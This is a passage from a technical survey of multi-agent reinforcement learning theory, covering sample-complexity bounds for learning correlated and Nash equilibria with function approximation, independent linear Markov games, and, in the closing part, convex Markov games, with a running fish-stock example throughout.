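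Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, avoid equilibrium backups by evaluating fixed policies. For every player $i$ and every joint policy $\pi$ in a chosen set $\Pi$, they require the class $\mathcal F_i$ to contain the action values $Q_i^\pi$ and, for each of its functions $f$, the backup

$$(\mathcal T_i^\pi f)(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\big[f(s',a')\big].$$

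This backup has no jumps, but the class must fit the values of many policies instead of one. In the original fish-stock game, player 1's value for mutual restraint this season is 4 if both players restrain from then on, 3.5 if only player 1 harvests, 2.5 if both harvest and 2 if only player 2 harvests. The other three joint actions empty the stock, so their values are always 3, 0 and 1. A class that fixes those three values and allows any value from 2 to 4 for mutual restraint satisfies both conditions.

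Alternatively, the class can consist of transition models. It then only has to contain the true model, since a model determines the values of every policy.

### How large a joint class can become

In a linear class, $Q_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ for a known feature vector $\phi$ with $d$ entries. A bound that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states or actions can still grow exponentially with the number of players, because $d$ may have to. With ten players and four actions each, one player's payoff table has over a million entries even in a one-shot game, and a linear class that can represent every such table needs at least that many features.

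Structure in the payoffs can make $d$ much smaller. In a polymatrix game, describing a player's payoff takes one 16-entry table for each of the nine opponents, or 144 numbers in total.

### The multi-agent decoupling coefficient

Even with a suitable function class, a learner has data only from the policies it has tried, while an equilibrium also depends on the value of untried deviations. Xiong and colleagues measure this difficulty with the multi-agent decoupling coefficient, which compares how well hypotheses fit old data with how well they predict the value of new policies.

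Let $f^1,\dots,f^T$ be any sequence of hypotheses for player $i$ and $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ any sequence of joint policies from $\Pi$. Write $V_{i,f}^\pi$ for the value that hypothesis $f$ predicts for $\pi$. Let $\ell_i^j(f,\pi)$ be the expected squared difference between $f$ and its backup $\mathcal T_i^\pi f$ on the states and actions of episode $j$, added up over the steps. In games with $H$ steps, the coefficient is the smallest $d_{\rm MA}\ge1$ such that, for every player, all such sequences and every $\lambda>0$,

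$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V_{i,f^t}^{\pi^t}-V_i^{\pi^t}\big)\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\ell_i^{\,j}(f^t,\pi^t)+\lambda d_{\rm MA}+6d_{\rm MA}H.$$

The left side is the prediction error, the total by which the hypotheses overestimate the policies' values. The double sum is the training error $E$ on earlier episodes. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the prediction error is at most $2\sqrt{d_{\rm MA}E}+6d_{\rm MA}H$. For example, suppose $d_{\rm MA}=20$, $H=10$ and each hypothesis has a total error of at most 10 on all the earlier episodes. The average overestimate is then at most 0.40 after 10,000 episodes and 0.03 after a million.

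When the coefficient is small, hypotheses that fit the old data can't keep overestimating the value of new policies. If the class has a separate value for every state and joint action, each unvisited combination can mislead the learner, so the coefficient grows with the number of combinations. For linear classes with $d$ features and total rewards of at most $R$, the coefficient is at most of order $R^2Hd$, up to logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues also bound it for multi-agent versions of several other single-agent conditions, such as a low Bellman eluder dimension, which limits how often a new policy can reveal an error that earlier ones did not.

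The single-agent coefficient covers only the policy that is best under the current hypothesis. The multi-agent version has to cover any policy, because an equilibrium policy need not be the best one for any player.

### MAMEX and the solver it needs

Xiong and colleagues use the coefficient to analyse an algorithm called MAMEX (Multi-Agent Maximize-to-Explore). One learner controls all the players and repeats three steps:

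1. For each player $i$ and each joint policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, it computes an optimistic value,
$$\bar V_i(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F_i}\big\{V_{i,f}^{\pi}-\eta\,L_i(f,\pi)\big\},$$
where $L_i$ measures how badly $f$ fits the data so far.
2. It treats whole policies as the actions of a one-shot game with payoffs $\bar V_i$, and a solver returns a Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium or CCE of that game.
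3. It draws a joint policy from the equilibrium, plays it for one episode and adds the result to the data.

The penalty $\eta L_i$ determines how long the learner stays optimistic. For a run of 10,000 episodes, $\eta=4/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.04$. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a value of 4 for some policy and another predicts 3. Early on, their losses might be 5 and 1, giving scores of 3.8 and 2.96, so the optimistic value is 3.8. If the losses later reach 50 and 10, the scores are 2 and 2.6, and the learner switches to the lower prediction.

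Let the regret be the sum, over all episodes and players, of the most that each player could have gained by deviating. With high probability, it is at most of order

$$n\sqrt T\,\big(H\Upsilon+d_{\rm MA}\big)+n\,d_{\rm MA}H,\qquad \Upsilon=R^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|\,|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of players, $\delta$ the probability of failure and $|\mathcal F|$ the size of the largest player's class, or of a fine grid over it if the class is infinite. For small $\varepsilon$, about $n^2(H\Upsilon+d_{\rm MA})^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes therefore give an average gain from deviating of at most $\varepsilon$. For a CCE, the players can use a shared seed to choose one episode's policy at random. If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, they have to settle on a single episode's policy, because a mixture of product policies is generally correlated.

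The number of episodes is polynomial in $n$ only if $d_{\rm MA}$ and $\Upsilon$ are, and for unrestricted payoff tables both can grow with the number of joint actions. If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is also proportional to the number of states, which removes the benefit of function approximation. Xiong and colleagues suggest using policies with a limited number of parameters, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ roughly proportional to that number. The resulting equilibrium protects only against deviations to policies of the same kind. The version of MAMEX that fits transition models has no $\log|\Pi|$ term.

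MAMEX is thus sample-efficient under these conditions, but it has no polynomial bound on running time. With two players, 20 states, two actions and ten steps, each player has $2^{200}$ deterministic policies, and the algorithm must compute an optimistic value for every pair before calling the solver. A single player can avoid this enumeration by maximising over policies and hypotheses together. In a game, the solver has to compare each policy with its possible deviations, so it needs a separate value for each.

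Solving the one-shot game is also difficult. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. For correlated equilibria, MAMEX uses the normal-form version, in which players see their whole recommended policy in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues show why plain backward induction doesn't find such an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can stop and take 1.25, or continue to a game that pays players 1 and 2 respectively 2 and 1 if both choose B, 1 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing otherwise. If a fair coin decides whether both play B or both play S, continuing gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1.5, so backward induction selects it. But if player 1 sees in advance that the recommendation is S, continuing gives only 1, and player 1 prefers to stop.

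Their algorithm avoids this by finding, in each state, a correlated equilibrium in which a player expects the same payoff from every recommendation, up to a small error. But the algorithm requires a known Markov game. MAMEX may use a different hypothesis for each policy's optimistic value, so these values need not fit any single Markov game.

### Why learning an equilibrium involves hidden rewards

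*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster et al., 2023) studies how much data any algorithm needs, regardless of computation time. A central learner controls all the players and knows a class $\mathcal M$ of games that includes the true game $M$. In each of $T$ rounds, it chooses a joint policy and observes the players' rewards and the course of play. After the last round, it outputs a policy $\pi$, whose error $h_M(\pi)$ is the sum of the players' largest gains from deviating in $M$.

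A single agent that tries a policy gets a noisy measurement of how good it is. When several players try a joint policy, they observe their rewards but not $h_M(\pi)$. For example, if both players restrain in a one-season fish-stock game, each gets a reward of 2. They have to try other joint actions to learn that harvesting would have given a reward of 3.

The learner thus faces a single-agent problem with the hidden reward $-h_M(\pi)$. Foster and colleagues also prove the converse, that any single-agent problem with hidden rewards can be turned into a two-player zero-sum game that needs almost the same amount of data. One example of a hidden-reward problem is choosing a medical treatment when test results help identify the disease but the treatment's benefit is never observed.

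In the constructed game, player 1 takes the place of the original learner, and player 2's options ensure that good decisions in the original problem correspond to equilibria. The players observe their rewards, but only a few of a very large number of actions give informative ones. If the total number of actions is a large enough polynomial in $T$, the learner is unlikely to find these few within $T$ rounds.

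### Upper and lower bounds that cannot meet

Foster and colleagues measure the difficulty of a class of games with a multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient. It is the largest error that can remain when the true game is hard to distinguish from a reference game $\bar M$, which stands for the learner's current estimate:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\inf_{p,q}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[h_M(\pi)\big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\big[D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

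The learner explores with policies drawn from $q$ and outputs one drawn from $p$. The Hellinger distance $D$ measures how much the observations from two games differ. The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, is the largest value over all reference games that are mixtures of games in $\mathcal M$.

After $T$ rounds, the best achievable error is at most about $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\log|\mathcal M|/T}$. The lower bound has the same form but uses a smaller $\varepsilon$. In many classes $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, say $C\varepsilon$, and for a fixed number of players the bounds are then roughly

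$$\frac{C^2}{T}\ \lesssim\ \text{error}\ \lesssim\ C\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal M|}{T}}.$$

For CCEs of two-player one-shot games, $C^2$ is about the sum of the players' action counts. If each player has ten actions and the target error is 0.01, the lower bound is about 2,000 rounds and the upper bound is about $200{,}000 \log|\mathcal M|$ rounds, ignoring constants.

With a single agent and observed rewards, the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors if $\log|\mathcal M|$ is small. With several players, no similar coefficient can make them agree. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of two-player zero-sum games and match each game in one with a game in the other. Matched games have the same expected payoffs for every joint policy, and any two games in one class are as far apart as their counterparts in the other. Yet finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium takes about $1/\varepsilon$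 rounds in one class and at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the other, up to logarithmic factors.

Any measure that uses only expected payoffs and distances between pairs of games gives both classes the same score, so it can't predict the right number for both. The result also holds for other common distances, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It leaves open whether a different kind of measure could do better.

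### When the curse of multiagents is avoidable

Foster and colleagues bound a close variant of the coefficient for a game by a sum of single-agent coefficients, one for each player facing the worst environment the others could create. They use Kakutani's theorem to show that all players can simultaneously explore well in response to each other. For one-shot games, $C$ is then at most of order $\sqrt{n\sum_iA_i}$, which depends on the sum of the action counts, not their product. They prove a similar bound for Markov games when the reference game is in the class.

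The curse instead comes from $\log|\mathcal M|$, which measures how hard the game is to estimate. For ten players with four actions each, $\log|\mathcal M|$ is about a million, because the learner has to estimate every entry of the payoff tables.

For correlated equilibria and CCEs, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose bound replaces $\log|\mathcal M|$ with the logarithm of the number of deviations available to a player. For a CCE in this example, a player can switch to one of four actions or not deviate, so this term falls from a million to $\log5\approx1.6$. For one-shot games, the resulting error is of order $\sqrt{A/T}$ times a polynomial in the number of players, where $A$ is the number of actions per player.

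The new bound requires the coefficient to be small even after adding all mixtures of games to the class. In a mixture, one of several games is drawn at random at the start of each round, and the players are not told which. This matters little for one-shot games, because the average of several payoff tables is another payoff table. But a mixture of Markov games is generally not a Markov game, because early transitions give information about which game was drawn. The coefficient can then be exponentially large even with few states. V-learning avoids the curse in Markov games with few states, but its proof uses the structure of those games directly.

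No comparable bound is possible for Nash equilibria. Foster and colleagues give a class of $n$-player games with two actions per player in which the CCE bound is polynomial in $n$, but any algorithm needs exponentially many samples to find a Nash equilibrium with a small constant error per player. Even unlimited computing power would therefore not remove the curse of multiagents for Nash equilibria in general.

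The bound can fail even for two-player zero-sum games if the rules restrict how the players may randomise. For one such class, the bound would give about $\log(N/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ samples, but any algorithm needs at least order $\sqrt N$. With $N=10^{12}$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two expressions are about 3,200 and one million. If the players may randomise freely, equilibrium collapse rules out such examples.

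All these results assume one learner controls every player. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* instead gives guarantees for one learner against an opponent that adapts to it.

### A neural-network method without a guarantee

Practical methods often use neural networks, for which we usually can't verify completeness or bound the coefficients described above. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, Φ-AC, which is designed to find correlated equilibria with a high total payoff.

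Each player has an actor, a network that chooses its actions from its own observations. During training, a central critic sees the whole state and all the actions. It estimates each player's action values and its regret for every alternative action $b$,

$$\max\big(0,\ Q_i(s,b,a_{-i})-Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

The critic produces all these estimates at once, so the algorithm doesn't have to replay the game with each alternative. The actors then give more probability to actions with high accumulated regret.

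Low regret doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so training maximises the sum of their values while trying to keep each player's regret below 0.15. Each player has a penalty weight that rises while that player's regret is above this limit and falls while it is below. The players explore widely at first, since the critic can't estimate regret well for actions that no player has tried.

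Lee and colleagues compare Φ-AC with four established methods. MADDPG, MAPPO and COMA adjust policies by gradient steps with the help of a central critic. QMIX fits a single team value that may only rise when a player's own value estimate rises. In Spread, players try to cover landmarks without colliding, and in Tag, some players chase others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, so overharvesting destroys the supply, as in the fish-stock game. The table gives averages over five runs:

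| Measure | Φ-AC | MAPPO | MADDPG | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: reward | −42.2 | −55.7 | −53.6 | −88.5 | −91.2 |
| Spread: regret | 460 | 988 | 2,178 | 390 | 44 |
| Tag: reward | 12.6 | 227.7 | 6.8 | – | – |
| Tag: regret | 482 | 1,085 | 1,410 | – | – |
| Tag: gap between players' regrets | 54 | 2,192 | 2,322 | – | – |
| Harvest: total reward | 134.3 | 116.6 | – | 94.5 | – |
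| Harvest: inequality (Gini) | 0.26 | 0.18 | – | 0.40 | – |

Φ-AC has the highest reward in Spread and Harvest. In Tag, MAPPO's reward is about 18 times higher than Φ-AC's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to one side dominating the other, citing the large gap in regret. On their sustainability score for Harvest, which combines reward and equality, Φ-AC gets 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, but MAPPO's score has a standard deviation of 7.6, so five runs are weak evidence of a difference.

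The evidence that Φ-AC reaches an equilibrium is weaker still. In Harvest, the gap from a correlated equilibrium is measured using the critic's estimate of regret. A stronger test would train a new player to exploit the finished policies. Φ-AC also learns to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 25 rounds, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. If the players know which round is the last, cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium. Defecting in that round gains 2, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round. In this case, Φ-AC may have raised the total payoff by learning policies that are not an equilibrium.

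Lee and colleagues sketch a proof that play approaches an approximate correlated equilibrium if the critic estimates regret to within a fixed error for every state and joint action. They don't show how much data the critic would need to be that accurate, or that training would keep regret below the limit. A general guarantee for the finished policies would also be computationally hard to achieve. If the actors all see the state and randomise independently, their joint policy is a product policy, and any product policy that is a correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. No polynomial-time training method can find a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game unless P = PPAD.

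## A separate function class for each player

An independent function class takes only the state and one player's own action as input, rather than the joint action. Some practical methods already use such classes. In independent PPO, for example, each player runs a single-agent algorithm on its own data, and this often works well even though the other players keep changing their policies. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) introduced independent linear Markov games, in which players with separate linear classes can find a CCE in polynomially many episodes.

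### What has to be linear

Suppose the other players follow $\pi_{-i}$ and a function $V$ gives the value of each next state. For player $i$, taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ is then worth

$$Q_i^{\pi_{-i},V}(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}(s)}\big[r_i(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}V(s')\big].$$

A game is independent linear for a class $\Pi$ of product policies if each player $i$ has a known feature vector $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ such that, for every $\pi_{-i}$ from $\Pi$ and every $V$ within the range of possible payoffs, some weights $\theta$ satisfy $Q_i^{\pi_{-i},V}(s,a_i)=\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\theta$ in all states. The weights may depend on $\pi_{-i}$ and $V$, but the features may not. This is stronger than completeness, which requires the same only for $V$ in the player's function class.

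In the one-season fish-stock game, if player 2 restrains with probability $y$, player 1's expected payoff is $2y$ from restraining and $1+2y$ from harvesting. A joint model stores four fixed numbers for player 1, while a separate model stores two numbers that change with $y$.

The saving grows quickly with the number of players, because the action counts add up across players instead of multiplying. With 100 states, ten players and four actions each, a joint table has $100\times4^{10}$ entries per player, or about 105 million. A separate table has $100\times4=400$ entries per player, or 4,000 for all ten.

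### Games that fit

Every finite game satisfies the assumption for all policies if each player has one feature for each pair of a state and their own action, but these features don't reduce the dependence on the number of states. The assumption also covers linear Markov decision processes, the single-player case in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

Grouping similar states is a simple way to handle many states with several players. If all states in a group have the same rewards and next-state distributions, a player needs only one feature for each pair of a group and one of its own actions. If the $10^{20}$ states of the ten fishing grounds were sorted into 50 such groups, a player with two actions would need 100 features. Here $\Pi$ contains only policies that treat all states in a group alike.

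Separate classes can also handle many actions, as in congestion games. Each player picks a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and a facility's reward depends on how many players use it. Once the other players' policies are fixed, each facility $f$ has an expected reward $w_f$ for a player who uses it, and an action's expected reward is the sum of $w_f$ over its facilities. A linear function with one feature per facility can therefore represent the player's expected rewards. With 20 facilities, this takes 20 features for up to about a million actions.

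### How an opponent's policy can break linearity

Suppose the stock in a one-season game can have any level $x$ between 0 and 1, and all rewards are $x$ times those in the original table. Player 1's features are $(x,0)$ for restraining and $(0,x)$ for harvesting. If the other player restrains with the same probability $y$ at every level, restraining is worth $2yx$ to player 1 and harvesting is worth $(1+2y)x$. Both values are linear in the features.

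If the other player instead restrains only when $x\ge\tfrac12$, restraining is worth 0 to player 1 at $x=0.4$ and 2 at $x=1$. Any linear function of these features that is 0 at $x=0.4$ is 0 at every level, so none fits both values. A joint class with four features, $x$ times an indicator for each joint action, describes the rewards exactly, whatever the policies.

Adding a few features would not solve this in general. Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin, in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, prove that if linearity has to hold for all Markov policies, the game is "essentially tabular". They compare two policies of the other players that differ only in one state $s^*$. Let $v$ be the difference between the two weight vectors:

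- In every other state the two policies are identical, so $\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top v=0$.
- If the change affects the next state reached from $s^*$, some $V$ and some action $a_i$ give $\phi_i(s^*,a_i)^\top v\ne0$.

The features of $s^*$ therefore point in a direction that no linear combination of other states' features can produce. With $d$ features per player, at most $d$ states can have this property for each player, or $dm$ for all $m$ players. With ten players and 20 features per player, the players' actions can influence transitions in at most 200 states at each step.

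*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends the model to uncertain transitions. It requires linearity for every joint policy, so this limit applies to its result too. Gai and Shi describe their assumption as weaker than joint linearity, but the fishing example satisfies joint linearity without satisfying theirs.

The two 2023 papers therefore have to restrict the class $\Pi$, and they do so in different ways. Wang and colleagues use linear argmax policies, which take the action with the highest $\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top w$ for some weights $w$. In the fishing example, each of these policies takes the same action at every positive level, so linearity holds.

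Cui and colleagues instead require linearity for the policies their algorithm evaluates. With the standard exponential-weights rule, a player in the fishing example would restrain with probability $1/(1+e^{cx})$, where $c$ changes during learning. At $c=2$, restraint is worth 0.09 to the other player at $x=0.1$ and 0.24 at $x=1$. A linear function would have to grow tenfold between those points. Their theorem allows for such errors. If the best linear fit is off by at most $\nu$ in total over a run, the result is an $(\varepsilon+4\nu)$-CCE. But $\nu$ is hard to bound in advance, because the relevant policies depend on how the learning goes.

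### Why old data go stale

If the other player restrains with probability 0.9 early in learning and 0.1 later, the value of harvesting in the one-season fish-stock game falls from 2.8 to 1.2. A player who averages equal amounts of old and new data estimates 2.0, which is wrong for both periods. In a joint model the old data would remain valid, because harvesting against a restraining player always gives a reward of 3. The regression target also changes because it includes the estimated value of the next state, which the player keeps revising.

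Cui and colleagues use policy replay, which stores past policies and runs them again to collect fresh data, whereas single-agent methods usually rely on experience replay, which reuses stored observations. Running the stored policies brings the players back to the states they have learned to reach, and the new observations reflect what the other players do now. SPoCMAR does something similar in finite games.

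Their algorithm, PReFI, repeats three stages:

1. For each step $h$ from the last to the first, the players go through many learning rounds. In each round, every player $i$ gets its own batch of episodes. The players follow randomly chosen stored policies for $h-1$ steps. At step $h$, player $i$ continues with the stored policy and the others switch to their current ones.
2. Player $i$ fits its weights by least squares and adds a bonus for actions whose features the batch covers poorly. This gives it an optimistic value for each of its actions in any state. A no-regret algorithm uses these values to update its policy. The joint policy for step $h$ picks one of the rounds with a shared seed and plays the policies from that round.
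3. The players run the new joint policy from the start and measure how much its features add to the data they already have. Once the total for some player and step passes a threshold, they store the policy and return to the first stage.

Features with $d$ dimensions can be new only a limited number of times, so the players store at most about $mHd$ policies, up to logarithmic factors. PReFI also computes a pessimistic value for each policy and outputs the policy with the smallest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic values.

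### Separating exploration from equilibrium learning

V-learning's bandit algorithms explore actions and learn the equilibrium at the same time. Extending this to linear features would require a bandit algorithm that handles changing states and arbitrarily changing rewards, with guarantees in every state, and nobody knows how to build one. PReFI avoids the problem because it controls all the players, so it can keep their policies fixed while it collects a batch of data. The regression then estimates the value of every action, including those the player did not take. The no-regret algorithm therefore doesn't have to explore, and exploration comes from the stored policies and bonuses instead.

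The drawback is the number of episodes. PReFI needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, each with a batch of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 instead of 100, before the other factors. The full bound for a CCE is

$$\frac{m^4H^{10}d^4\log A}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any player. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes another factor of $A$.

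PReFI needs only a shared seed and a few bits of communication each time the players update the set of stored policies. A version without communication needs more episodes.

AVLPR, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, also replays policies but updates after single observations instead of batches. The player collecting data picks an action uniformly at random at step $h$ to learn about all its actions. The no-regret algorithm adds random noise to the estimated weights and takes the best action, which keeps the policies within the linear argmax class. AVLPR replays its policies only when the data have grown substantially, which happens a logarithmic number of times. It needs about $d^4H^6m^2A^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which saves a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ but depends heavily on the number of actions.

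Both papers also improve the results for finite games. Their algorithms find a time-dependent Markov CCE in about $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the example used earlier to compare SPoCMAR with V-learning, this bound is $5\times10^{10}$ episodes, a million times smaller than SPoCMAR's but still 1,000 times larger than V-learning's bound for a non-Markov CCE.

### Better bounds

*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) combines the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. AVLPR needs a fixed limit, known in advance, on how far each new policy can be from equilibrium, and it gets this limit by exploring uniformly. Dai and colleagues replace the fixed limit with an estimate from the data, which only has to be small on average.

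Such an estimate can occasionally be very large, so the players repeat the learning several times. Each attempt has at least an even chance of producing an estimate no more than twice the average, so the chance that 20 attempts all exceed that bound is below one in a million. In each state, the players then use the attempt with the smallest total estimate. They must all use the same attempt because each player's gain from deviating depends on the others' policies.

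Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation*, get a smaller bound by assuming local access, which means the learner can return to any state it has visited and try any action there. Many video games allow this by letting players reload a saved position. Each player keeps a core set of state-action pairs whose features represent those of other pairs well, and samples only from this set. If play reaches a state that the core sets cover poorly, the players add to them and restart learning. At the end, they test both the policy and approximate best responses to it, since a deviating player might otherwise profit in states the players know little about.

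The table leaves out all logarithms except $\log S$. The form of Fan and colleagues' bound depends on whether $\log S/d$ or $A$ is smaller, and on whether the smaller one exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$.

| Source | Accuracy | Players | Actions | States | Features and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $m^4$ | none | none | $d^4H^{10}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^2$ | $A^5$ | none | $d^4H^6$ |
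| Dai and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^4$ | none | $\log S$ | $d^5H^6$ |
| Fan and colleagues, $\log S/d$ smaller | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^2$ | none | $\log S$ | $d^2H^6$ |
| Fan and colleagues, $A$ smaller | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^2$ | $A$ | none | $d^3H^6$ |
| Fan and colleagues, both above $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $m^2$ | none | none | $d^5H^{14}$ |

For a game with ten players, five actions per player, ten steps, 20 features and $10^{20}$ states, the bounds at an error of 0.1 are about $2\times10^{23}$ for Cui and colleagues, $5\times10^{18}$ for Wang and colleagues, $10^{20}$ for Dai and colleagues and $2\times10^{14}$ for Fan and colleagues. With 100 actions per player, Wang and colleagues' bound rises to about $2\times10^{25}$ and the others stay the same. All are far too large to use directly. They are also not strictly comparable, because the papers assume linearity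 for different policies and Fan and colleagues count single steps rather than episodes.

Finite games are a special case, so lower bounds for them carry over. Fan and colleagues use this to show that some games need at least order $dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, even if the learner can sample any state and action. With that access, their upper bound is about $mdH^5\log S/\varepsilon^2$ when the number of states is not too large, which leaves a gap of $mH\log S$. The gap is much wider for players who can only play from the start. The bound of Dai and colleagues grows as $d^5$, while the lower bound grows as $d$, so with 20 features this difference alone contributes a factor of 160,000 to the gap.

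No algorithm yet combines the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, at most a logarithmic dependence on actions and no dependence on states. A factor of $\log S$ is only about 46 for $10^{20}$ states, but it makes the bound infinite for a continuous state space. In 2026, Gai and Shi still cited Dai and colleagues' work as the latest refinement for ordinary games.

Aggregative games also simplify the players' interaction by letting each player's rewards depend only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as the total catch. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) finds a CCE of these games in about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. V-learning already has the same bound without this restriction, so the extra structure does not yet reduce the number of episodes.

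### Equilibrium within a policy class

For classes that need not be linear, Wang and colleagues settle for a weaker equilibrium. Give each player $i$ a set $\Pi_i$ of Markov policies. A joint policy $\Lambda$ is a policy-class-restricted $\varepsilon$-CCE if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to a policy in its own set:

$$\max_{\pi_i'\in\Pi_i}V_i^{\pi_i'\times\Lambda_{-i}}(s_1)\ \le\ V_i^{\Lambda}(s_1)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every player }i,$$

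where $s_1$ is the starting state.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the policy sets. If they contain only restraint, mutual restraint passes the test even in a one-season fish-stock game. The guarantee can be weak even if $\Pi_i$ contains every Markov policy. Wang and colleagues construct a game with rewards between 0 and 1 in which no Markov deviation helps, but a history-dependent one gains at least $H/4$. As in the repeated matching-pennies example, a deviating player can learn from early moves what the others will do later.

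In DOPMD, the algorithm for this equilibrium, each player keeps a probability distribution over all its policies. In each round, every player draws one policy. The players then take turns exploring while the others keep playing the policies they drew. The exploring player repeatedly tries the policy whose value is most uncertain given the data, until it can estimate the values of all its policies. It then shifts probability towards the better ones.

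Because the others' policies stay fixed during exploration, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and single-agent conditions are enough. The class must contain the backups of its own functions, but not of every possible $V$, and must have a bounded Bellman eluder dimension $d_i$. The number of episodes is about

$$\frac{H^6\big(\sum_i d_i\big)\log^2\!\big(\sum_i|\Pi_i||\mathcal F_i|\big)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

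where $\mathcal F_i$ is player $i$'s function class. The players' dimensions add up, so the bound avoids the curse of multiagents. The running time is less favourable, since the algorithm has to reweight every policy in $\Pi_i$.

DOPMD can learn the weaker equilibrium, a restricted CCE, in linear quadratic games. In these games, the state is a vector, such as the positions and speeds of several vehicles. The next state is linear in the current state and the actions, plus noise, and rewards are quadratic. If all players use policies that are linear in the state, their values are quadratic, and $d_i$ is of order $(d_S+d_{A,i})^2$, where $d_S$ and $d_{A,i}$ are the dimensions of the state and of player $i$'s action. AVLPR probably can't be applied, because its exploration bonus makes the estimated values non-quadratic, so their backups fall outside the function class.

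### Linear Markov potential games

If a game has a potential function and a separate linear function class for each player, the players can learn a Nash equilibrium. Cui and colleagues adapt Nash-CA, which changes one player's policy at a time. While the others keep their policies fixed, the learning player faces a linear Markov decision process, so a single-agent algorithm can find that player's best response in about $H^6d^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

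With rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $mH$ in total, so there are at most about $mH/\varepsilon$ rounds with $m$ best responses each, which gives

$$\frac{m^2H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes in total. The resulting equilibrium is deterministic up to the approximation error, and linearity has to hold only for the policies that the players reach along the way.

In a congestion game with $F$ facilities, a better single-agent algorithm reduces the bound to $m^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$. With ten players, 20 roads and an error of 0.1, the bound is $4\times10^7$ rounds of play, compared with about $6\times10^{25}$ for the best earlier method without central control. A central learner needs about $2\times10^5$ rounds. The original Nash-CA would treat each of up to a million routes as a separate action.

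### Is the assumption necessary?

The argument about essentially tabular games shows that linearity can't hold for all policies if the players influence transitions in many states, but it doesn't show that learning needs linearity. No theorem shows that games outside the class require exponentially many samples. The general theory of Foster and colleagues doesn't settle whether they do, because its condition for avoiding the curse of multiagents can fail even in small finite games, all of which are independent linear.

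It is also unknown how far one can weaken the assumption. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the class must contain the backup of every possible $V$ or only the players' true action values. DOPMD works under a weaker form of completeness, but only for its restricted equilibrium, and nobody has proved that finding a full CCE requires a stronger form.

Foster and colleagues' lower bounds for a central learner also apply to players who learn separately without communicating, but it is not known how much more data such players might need.

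## Utilities that depend on how often states are visited

So far, every player has maximised a discounted sum of rewards, but some goals don't fit this form. A patrol robot may need to divide its time evenly between rooms, and a warehouse operator may accept robots hurrying past each other occasionally but not often. In both cases, the value of one more visit to a state depends on how often such visits already happen, so no fixed reward per visit can express the goal.

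*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a class of games for such goals. Each player's utility is a concave function of how often the player visits each state and takes each action there, so averaging two sets of frequencies gives a utility at least as high as the average of their two utilities. These games still have Nash equilibria in stationary policies, but value iteration, V-learning and other methods that store continuation values no longer work.

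### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a joint policy $\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which play visits each state and joint action:

$$\lambda^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Summing over the other players' actions gives player $i$'s own occupancy measure, $\lambda_i(s,a_i)$. If the fish stock starts Full and both players always harvest, half of the weight falls on the first season and half on the Empty stock, because $\gamma=0.5$.

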